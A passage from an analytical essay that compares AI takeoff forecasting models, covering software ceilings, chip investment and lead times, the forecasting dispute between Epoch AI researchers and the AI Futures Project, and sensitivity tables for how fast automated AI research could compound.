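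AI 2027 says its story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. The table uses its median inputs to check this. The multiplier rises as in the original forecast until it reaches the limit, then stays there.

| Highest multiplier | Calculated time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 2,000, as in AI 2027 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 10 months (3 days longer) |
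| 250 | 13 months |
| 100 | 20 months |
| 25 | 5 years |

The claim holds for the length of takeoff. The multiplier passes 1,000 only when two thirds of the research in the last stage is done. The rest would take humans alone 32 years, but at that speed it takes 12 days. Even a limit of 250 adds less than three months. A limit of 1,000 would matter more after superintelligence, because AI would do a thousand years' worth of human research each year instead of up to a million.

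But this check assumes that superintelligence is still possible. AI could keep improving if only the speed of research were limited. If the multiplier instead stopped at 1,000 because software had hit a ceiling, AI would never reach superintelligence on the same chips.

### When the ceiling matters

An example can separate a ceiling's effect on the start of takeoff from its effect on total progress. Suppose that software improves by three orders of magnitude between 2025 and the full automation of AI research. Without a ceiling, research would then become eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median. If the usual rate is half an order of magnitude a year, software would improve by four orders of magnitude in the first year after automation, ignoring any further acceleration.

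The table compares a hard cap, which has no effect until software reaches it, with GATE's gradual slowdown. Room and gains are in orders of magnitude.

| Ceiling, relative to 2025 | Room left at automation | First-year gain with a hard cap | Initial speedup under GATE's rule | First-year gain under GATE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 0.6 |
| 10⁸ | 5 | 4 | 5 times | 2.0 |
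| 10¹² | 9 | 4 | 6 times | 2.6 |

With a hard cap at 10⁴, takeoff starts at full speed and ends after three months. Under GATE's rule with the same ceiling, takeoff is slow from the first day, because ordinary progress has already used up three quarters of the room for improvement. A hard cap at 10¹² makes no difference in the first year, but GATE's rule with that ceiling reduces the year's gain by about a third. A distant ceiling can therefore slow the start of takeoff if the model assumes progress slows all the way to it. Davidson and Houlden's model avoids this by setting the initial speedup separately, so the ceiling affects only what happens afterwards.

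The ceiling has a larger effect on how far takeoff can go. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden count each order of magnitude below the ceiling as one year of ordinary AI progress. They roughly estimate that the SIAR is about six years of progress beyond full automation and superintelligence about ten. GATE's default ceiling leaves room for one year of progress, and the Full Takeoff Model's ceiling leaves room for six and a half, which is enough to reach the SIAR but not superintelligence.

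Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude and spread the probability evenly across that range, which implies a 40% chance that the ceiling is below 10. In those cases, software alone would fall short of superintelligence, however fast takeoff began. The ceiling is also one reason they don't expect 30 years of progress in one year. That would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, unless AI found a radically different way to make progress.

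If software improvements ran out, a takeoff could continue through more and better chips, but only as fast as companies could pay for the chips and manufacture them. Forethought estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that conventional computing needs to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow by about five more orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth.

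## Investment, revenue and chip supply during takeoff

Companies gain computing power through a feedback loop that is slower than the one in software research. They earn revenue from capable AI, or raise money from investors who expect it to bring in revenue. They spend the money on chips, which they use to train more capable AI and run more copies of it.

Investment can run well ahead of revenue, as it did at Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the expansion, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. In the largest deal, they agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five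 years. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the sale, promised to absorb part of the losses on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the part it doesn't back.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

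### How each model sets spending

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows fixed rules that change when investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential. Davidson assumes this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on:

- World spending on AI chips doubles every three years. Davidson guessed this rate from the growth of the chip industry, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.
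- The share of those chips in the largest training run about doubles each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson also describes this as a tripling, but the growth rate in the calculation is close to a doubling.
- Investment in chip research grows by 17% a year, up from about 4%, until it reaches 1% of world output.
- Investment in software research grows by 25% a year, up from about 20%.

Without AI's help, these rules increase the computation in the largest training run almost fourfold a year at first, and less than twofold a year once the share of chips reaches its cap. AI adds to this growth by taking over part of the chip research and by making the world economy grow faster, which raises spending on chips by the same percentage.

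GATE leaves these choices to its planner. In *GATE*, the resulting growth in effective compute is:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency − 30% + new chips / existing chips

The 30% allows for chips wearing out, and the last term compares the computing power of the year's new chips with that of the existing stock. Better software raises effective compute more than an equally large improvement in chip design, because it also improves existing chips. Suppose a year's new chips normally match the capacity of the existing stock. After wear, the stock ends the year at 1.7 times its original capacity. If the new chips were twice as good, it would end at 2.7 times. If software became twice as good, effective compute would end at 3.4 times its original level, and existing chips would improve immediately.

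AI 2027's takeoff calculation includes no growth in the leading company's training compute after March 2027, although in the story the company keeps expanding its data centres. The AI Futures Model includes growth in compute, but the forecasters project it in advance, so nothing AI does during takeoff can change it.

| Model | Spending on chips | Can AI speed up chip design? | Can AI speed up chip production? |
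|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Grows at fixed rates, plus any extra growth in world output | Yes, by doing research tasks | Only by enlarging the economy |
| GATE | Chosen by the planner | Only by enlarging the research budget | Only by enlarging the budget for chips |
| AI 2027 calculation | No new training compute | No | No |
| AI Futures Model | Projected in advance | No | No |

### Chip technology and chip production

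*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two loops besides the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
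|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many more to produce the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Chip technology has historically improved by about five doublings for each doubling of research, but that research included spending on equipment and experiments, so AI that adds only thinking would achieve less. All three probabilities leave out regulation and conflict.

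The delays come from manufacturing as well as research. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. A company could get enough chips for one large training run sooner by using a larger share of the new ones.

They expect AI to automate software research first because it needs no physical work and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices. Its experiments are also physical, which makes it harder to generate automatic feedback for training an AI. They expect chip production to be automated last because it needs advanced robots.

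The limits on chips are as uncertain as those on software. Only about two of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology are possible with the current type of chip. GATE caps the world's usable computing power at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what efficient conventional chips could deliver with 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. That is about eight and a half orders of magnitude above the capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, compared with 11 for the two chip loops together.

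### If the software loop fizzles

Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Further rapid progress depends on the chip feedback loops, which start slowly and eventually become very fast. In their gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak to accelerate progress, so it continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until automated chip production speeds it up.

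In the bumpy scenario, superintelligence could be a long way off. If software supplied three of the roughly ten orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden think it requires, chips would have to supply the other seven. At 2.5-fold to fourfold growth a year, that would take 12 to 18 years. Chip technology has room to improve by only six orders of magnitude, so it could not supply all seven alone. The wait would probably be shorter, because new chips make further software improvements possible and AI would speed up chip design and production.

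The AI Futures forecasters adjust for this by hand. Most of Lifland's December 2025 adjustment went to takeoffs lasting one to three years, whose probability rose from 17% to 30%. The probability of a takeoff in less than a year rose by four percentage points. The AI Futures Project also thinks its model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years, because the model leaves out the automation of chips and the wider economy.

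A 13-point increase for one to three years is large given how long it takes to build factories. Within three years, automation could improve chip designs, help upgrade existing factories and speed up data centre construction. But few new factories could be producing chips by then unless AI also made building them much faster. Halstead's later caps of two, five and ten years spread the effect over a longer period.

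### Spending and chips in late 2026

Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year.

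Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of Nvidia chips.

Leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total AI computing power. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI still used only about 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of that year, and the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half.

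Of the other models, the Full Takeoff Model most resembles this. Its largest projects also grow almost fourfold a year at first by taking a larger share of the world's chips, then slow down when that share can rise no further. But the sources of growth are different. Davidson expected world spending on chips to double every three years, while the cloud companies' capital spending has doubled about every 16 months. He also assumed that the largest training run's share of the world's chips would double each year, while OpenAI's share has grown by only about a third each year.

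AI revenue shows that the rush of investment came early by the model's standard. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so automating 6% would add about $3 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 and OpenAI's in November add up to about $100 billion. AI's total value to its users is higher, and the model also counts what AI could readily do but doesn't yet, but the gap is very large.

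The $25 trillion that GATE's planner invests in 2025 is far too high, but GATE also seems to make chips far too expensive when the world buys many at once. Under its cost formula, tripling the stock of chips in one year costs 78 times what the existing stock would cost at normal prices. The world tripled its stock of AI chips in 2025, starting from the equivalent of about 7 million H100s, which would cost about $200 billion at $30,000 each. Under the formula, that expansion would have cost about $16 trillion, but companies spent hundreds of billions on it.

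These errors partly cancel out. If the planner started with the same chips and spent the whole $25 trillion on new ones, it would add only slightly more computing power than the real world did.

### Can revenue and financing keep up?

OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026. In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune reported in December that annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion but had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI's plans still require rapid growth. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to at least 10 gigawatts in 2027. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, adding 8 gigawatts would cost more than $300 billion. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so other companies pay most of that upfront and recover it from OpenAI over several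 years.

Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend more on debt. Anthropic's deals suggest that lenders are willing to provide it, but those deals also rely on support from Google and Broadcom. Lenders may become more cautious if AI revenue stops growing.

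So far, chips have been in shorter supply than customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Lead times

Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates how long an AI company has to wait at different levels of investment:

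| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

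Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI argues that this delay will slow growth because investors don't know how much a much larger AI system will earn. They prefer to pay for a moderate expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next one. If OpenAI's stock of computing hardware kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. The longer lead times push that date back to about 2035.

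The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by late 2026. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the rate in that projection. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

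Long lead times also make compute easier to predict. Most of the data centres that will open in the next year are already under construction, so the AI Futures Model loses little accuracy over that period by projecting compute in advance. Over five years, companies could respond to what AI achieves during takeoff, so a fixed projection becomes much less reliable.

### One-year and five-year takeoffs

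If a company's training compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, that would directly contribute only 0.4 of the roughly ten orders of magnitude of progress in AI 2027's thirteen-month takeoff, and fourfold growth would contribute only 0.6. A company that decided to build a large data centre at the start of such a takeoff would probably not finish it before the takeoff ended.

New chips also run more AI researchers, but this makes little difference in one year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. In Davidson and Houlden's growth law, 4.6 times as many researchers make software progress only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas AI 2027's multiplier rises 400-fold during takeoff.

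Over five years, the direct contribution is larger and software progress has time to respond to it. The table shows the gains, in orders of magnitude, for three growth rates. It uses the ratio of 3.7 between software progress and compute growth from Lifland's December inputs to the AI Futures Model.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Compute gained in one year | Compute gained in five years | Five-year gain including software |
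|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold, as in the Full Takeoff Model after the cap | 0.3 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of new AI chips | 0.4 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 4-fold, like OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2025 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 14 |

If superintelligence takes ten orders of magnitude of progress, these growth rates determine whether a company gets there in five years. The software gains are approximate, because they take time to arrive and a software ceiling could end them early. They also depend heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves. With Lifland's August inputs, the ratio rises from 3.7 to about 10, assuming ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before.

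The supply of chips for a five-year takeoff therefore depends partly on when it starts. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. A takeoff that began in 2027 could still draw on chips now used for other work, but one that began in the early 2030s might find few left.

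For AI companies to keep growing fourfold a year after that, world spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, even with better chips. Even just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring that spending to $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE include that feedback, but AI 2027's calculation and the AI Futures Model do not.

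## The dispute between the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI researchers

The models include different feedback loops partly because their builders disagree about how AI will change the world. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, expects AI to change the world mainly by taking over ordinary work throughout the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expect it to take over AI research first and then improve very quickly inside AI companies.

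The argument goes back to at least November 2023, when Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. In the dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), they and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how many years it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Most of the direct exchange about takeoff took place in March and April 2025. In March, Epoch AI released GATE, and its newsletter published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another Epoch AI researcher. The two also compared their forecasts in a podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (2025). In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland answered the article in their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published on 26 April, explains why he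 expected slower progress and mentions *AI 2027* as an example of the forecasts he rejects.

By then Erdil was leaving Epoch AI. On 17 April, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) had introduced him and Tamay Besiroglu as co-founders of the startup Mechanize. Barnett is the third founder, and Epoch AI's podcast page now lists both him and Erdil as former employees. According to the launch statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company develops simulated workplaces and training data for automating the whole economy. Erdil and Barnett's article had advised AI companies to focus on ordinary office tasks, so the founders now have a commercial interest in that advice.

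### Does research create most of AI's value?

Erdil and Barnett first argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people think. They start with an official estimate that research funded by private firms raised US productivity by 0.2% a year between 1988 and 2022. Adding public research brings the contribution to about 0.4% a year, or about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour worked. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

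They conclude that automating ordinary labour would raise output much more than automating research. In the US economy, the elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so doubling labour would raise output by about 52%. They think the elasticity for research is about a fifth of that, so doubling research would add only about 9%. Even if research causes all growth in productivity that labour and capital do not explain, as an influential economics paper assumes, doubling it would add only about 23%.

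This claim is about research alone. In the comments on a forum copy of the article, Barnett explained that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and labour outside research, so automating ordinary work would speed up technology too.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's value may eventually come from outside research, but reply that research could still produce huge capabilities quickly. This answers the claim, because the share of AI's value that comes from research does not determine how fast AI improves. In their forecast, a company needs only 5% of its compute to run its AI researchers.

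The claim would matter for takeoff if companies had little reason to automate research. Erdil and Barnett point out that a company captures only part of the value of its discoveries. In the podcast, Barnett uses this to argue that Anthropic would not use much of its computing power for biology. But an AI company can use its own algorithmic discoveries in the next model it sells, so this argument is much weaker for AI research.

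### Would automated AI research accelerate?

Erdil and Barnett's second claim bears directly on takeoff. They accept that if research labour were all that mattered, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments, which extra researchers can replace only to a limited extent. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. Programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had also automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration.

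Erdil and Barnett admit that this evidence is poor and don't rule out an explosion, but they conclude that people should consider one unlikely until better evidence appears.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they estimate a higher *r*, the returns to software research, and expect it to stay well above 1 even with limited experiments. This is their weakest reply, because neither their guess about human research time nor their argument about new capabilities shows to what extent a more capable AI could manage without experiments. On that question they mostly refer readers to Davidson, although they did allow for scarce compute when they estimated their multipliers.

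The AI Futures Project's later work partly supports Erdil and Barnett. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs to the AI Futures Model, better research taste alone does not make progress accelerate in the median case. Lifland also told AXRP, speaking from memory, that unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times as fast in the new model.

However, the benefits of automation are no longer marginal. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speedup, though this is still too small to show whether the need to run experiments would prevent a speedup of 10 or 100 times.

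### Would AI take over other jobs first?

The third claim is that research requires such a wide range of abilities that AI will take over many other jobs before it can fully automate research. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only 6 of 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, including just one of the five most important. The other four include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires physical presence or complex use of computers.

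Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes abilities that would transfer to other fields. They still expect companies to automate it early, because companies have strong incentives to do so and can easily collect data on it, and because AI would only need to do mental work. They add that coding has been one of the easiest jobs to automate so far.

This is a good reply to the evidence about medical scientists, since AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples. It says less about the other abilities that Erdil and Barnett emphasise, such as keeping a long project on track. Erdil later applied the argument to AI research itself. He wrote that real workplaces are messy and that a focus on coding and reasoning leaves out much of what researchers do, so AI research should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye gave the answer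 "not yet" in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Even if Erdil is right about the abilities, AI companies could automate research first. Suppose AI became able to do AI research and most other office work in the same month. Its developer could use it for research immediately, while other businesses would have to reorganise their work and wait for enough chips. The developer's research might speed up greatly before the rest of the economy had changed much.

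### Erdil's case for slower progress

In April 2025, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. That would take seven or eight years if the revenue kept growing exponentially, but since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and very fast growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dot-com boom.

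Extrapolating revenue can't rule out a fast takeoff, because a software intelligence explosion would break the trend. Erdil's forecast therefore depends on such an explosion being unlikely. He points to the need for experiments and data, and adds that many of the most important algorithmic improvements seem to work only in large training runs. Software progress might therefore slow sharply if companies stopped getting more computing power.

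He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He called his arguments against an explosion "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, an explosion would be about as likely as not. Together, these estimates imply roughly an 80% chance that the arguments hold, which is high for arguments he considers weak.

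Erdil also expects AI to need enormous computing power. He assumes a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. All human brains together would then do nearly 10²⁵ FLOP per second, while Nvidia's data centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the world's brains around 2033. Erdil's estimate of 20 years assumes the world eventually spends $10 trillion a year on computing.

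This argument applies much more to the whole economy than to AI research. Erdil assumes that matching one person takes about one H100 chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could run an AI counterpart for each of several thousand researchers on less than 1% of its chips.

His point about speed more directly challenges *AI 2027*, whose superhuman coder has to finish its tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like those of OpenAI's research agent Deep Research. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder work.

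### Differences within Epoch AI

Epoch AI has no official position in this dispute. It says on the page for its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, that posts reflect their authors' views, which it does not necessarily endorse.

In the podcast, Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Their forecasts differed by a factor of about three, which Barnett noted was about as large as the gap between his own forecast and that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

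Barnett and Erdil agreed on how AI would have its effect. Barnett described what he called a standard view at Epoch AI, that most of AI's effect will come from doing the ordinary mental and physical work that people do now. Erdil argued that AI had improved much less at planning and adapting to changing circumstances than at mathematics, although most jobs depend more on planning and adapting.

Erdil and Barnett may disagree partly because they started with different forecasts. Before studying AI, Erdil would have guessed that growth of 30% a year was about 200 years away, and Barnett would have guessed the late 21st century. Barnett asked whether Erdil should expect to keep shortening his forecast, and so should shorten it all at once. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

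The table adds Anson Ho, who worked on GATE, and Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics.

| Person | Expected pace | View of automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | About 20 years until AI can do all remote work (April 2025) | About a 10% chance of tenfold faster software progress on limited chips within a decade |
| Barnett | 10 to 15 years until growth exceeds 5% a year (March 2025) | A software-only explosion is unlikely by default; broad automation matters more |
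| Ho | Close to Barnett's, according to Barnett | Estimated with Whitfill that *r* is above 1, but considers the data weak |
| Trammell | No date | Would probably cause a technological explosion, though limits on parallel work could delay it |

Trammell's view is further from Erdil and Barnett's than his warnings about parallel work might suggest. Erdil and Barnett wrote that even after AI takes over research, it would speed up science mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. Trammell (2026) writes that automating research will "doubtless greatly accelerate innovation" in many fields, including AI. But he cautions that economists can't tell when an explosion would happen, or be sure that it would, until they measure how many researchers can usefully work at once.

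### How the two sides have moved

Erdil's median estimate of the time until AI could do essentially all remote work fell from 40 years in 2023 to about 30 in the podcast and 20 in his April 2025 article, although the exact question varied. He said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and, more importantly, about its revenue. In 2023 he thought leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By March 2025 he expected them to reach it in 2028 or 2029. Both OpenAI and Anthropic passed $30 billion a year in 2026.

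Kokotajlo's forecast, by contrast, moved later for a time. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and had since moved to about 2030. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecasts earlier again in its 2026 updates.

Part of the earlier delay came from correcting how *AI 2027*'s timelines model handled diminishing returns. After the correction, automated research contributed much less to progress before the Automated Coder. Lifland credited Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, neither of them from Epoch AI, with pointing out problems in the model.

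The AI Futures Project's newer model also includes experiment compute and, since August 2026, the time it takes to retrain a model. These changes address some of the bottlenecks that Erdil and Barnett described. Lifland also considers slow takeoffs plausible. In the AXRP interview, he put the 80th percentile for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at about ten years.

### What still divides them

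Both sides are confident that AI will eventually match or surpass people at almost everything, and both expect it to make the economy grow very fast. They disagree about what has to grow for AI to keep improving quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland think better software and better research taste could take AI most of the way to superintelligence on the chips a company already has. Erdil thinks computing power and data have to grow as well, and that they can grow fast enough only if AI has already automated much of the economy.

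The early models could not settle this dispute because each left out the other side's main mechanism. In GATE, AI can't do research directly, and Lifland has said that the disagreement with GATE is partly about its framework rather than its parameters. Lifland has also expressed sympathy for critics who feel the same way about *AI 2027*, but denies that its model assumes a software intelligence explosion, because users can enter numbers that make one unlikely.

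That is true, but someone who shares Erdil's view could use those numbers only to make takeoff slower. Neither *AI 2027*'s calculation nor the AI Futures Model accounts for AI-driven economic growth increasing the supply of chips for further progress.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning the public would get. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to displace large numbers of workers, in several waves, before it greatly speeds up science or economic growth. They think this would profoundly change public opinion about AI. In *AI 2027*, most of the takeoff happens within a year, and the leading company's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of anything outsiders can see. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race between companies would probably narrow that gap, and he now considers a close race more likely than the scenario assumed.

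## How much of the difference each assumption explains

Readers can't tell from the published medians which assumption matters most, because the models start and stop at different points and differ in several inputs at once. A simple way to separate the effects is to apply one growth law to the same stretch of progress and change one assumption at a time. The results below illustrate this approach and don't come from running any published model.

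The table gives the time from when AI does all AI research to when software is a million times better (about 20 doublings), as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes. The stock of chips stays fixed. Under Forethought's growth law, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where *r* is the returns to software research and λ is how much progress speeds up when research labour grows.

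| r | 20 doublings, λ = 1 | 40 doublings, λ = 1 | 20 doublings, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 164 | 5,400 | 34 |

The table includes a column for 40 doublings because "a millionfold" can mean different things. The growth law measures a doubling by its effect on research. Davidson and Houlden treat a doubling of training efficiency as worth about two of these, so a millionfold gain in training efficiency, which is about 20 doublings, would count as about 40. They cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

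### Why 4 and 2 are closer than 1.2 and 0.8

With λ at 1, cutting *r* from 4 to 2 lengthens the run by less than the time the first doubling takes, but cutting it from 1.2 to 0.8 makes the run 20 times as long.

When *r* is well above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that the first few take up most of the time. If *r* is 4, even an endless series would last only 2.5 times as long as the first doubling, and if *r* is 2, only 3.4 times as long. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the last few take up most of the time. If *r* is 0.8, the twentieth doubling alone takes 27 times as long as the first, more than three times the length of the whole run when *r* is 1.2.

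The total changes gradually as *r* crosses 1. With λ at 1, the total is 15 if *r* is 1.05 and 29 if it is 0.95. The difference becomes very large only when *r* is well below 1 or the endpoint is far away.

A low λ makes *r* much less important. At λ = 0.3, the run with an *r* of 0.8 takes about five times as long as the run with an *r* of 4, compared with 66 times at λ = 1. When λ is low, each change in research labour has less effect on speed, so the feedback needs more doublings to speed progress up or slow it down.

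### From doublings to months

Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by its effect on research, has recently doubled every three months, so 20 doublings would take five years at that pace. With their median inputs (an initial speedup of 8, an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 0.3), the first doubling takes 11 days. Without a software ceiling, all 20 take 5.5 months.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from that starting case, largest first. The values for *r*, the initial speedup, λ and the ceiling are the ends of Davidson and Houlden's ranges.

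| Assumption | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4: 44 years | 3.6: 2.6 months |
| Initial speedup | 2 times: 22 months | 32 times: 1.4 months |
| Cap on the speed of progress | 2 times today's: 30 months | 32 times today's: 5.5 months |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 24 doublings: 15 months | 64 doublings: 6.5 months |
| Finish line | 40 doublings: 8.3 months | 20 doublings: 5.5 months |
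| λ, with the initial speedup unchanged | 0.15: 6.4 months | 0.6: 4.2 months |
| Growth in chips | None: 5.5 months | Fourfold a year: 4.7 months |

The highest value of *r* shortens the run by less than three months, while the lowest lengthens it by more than four decades. But *r* has to be well below 1 for a slow takeoff. The run takes 13 months when *r* is 0.8, and two years when *r* is about two thirds. Davidson and Houlden's range implies a 23% chance that *r* is that low.

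Davidson and Houlden point out that doubling the initial speedup makes the whole software intelligence explosion happen twice as fast. This effect is the same at every value of *r*, whereas changes in *r* matter little once *r* is high.

A cap on the speed of progress matters only if progress would otherwise exceed it. In the starting case, progress never gets much faster than 15 times today's pace, so a cap of 32 times has no effect. A cap of about 6 times, which corresponds to the estimate of ρ from US manufacturing, is below the initial speedup and lengthens the run to 11 months.

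With stronger feedback, a cap can also make *r* almost irrelevant. If λ is 1, the run takes 28 days with an *r* of 4 and 39 days with an *r* of 2. A cap of 32 raises these to 71 and 75 days, because both runs reach the cap early and stay there.

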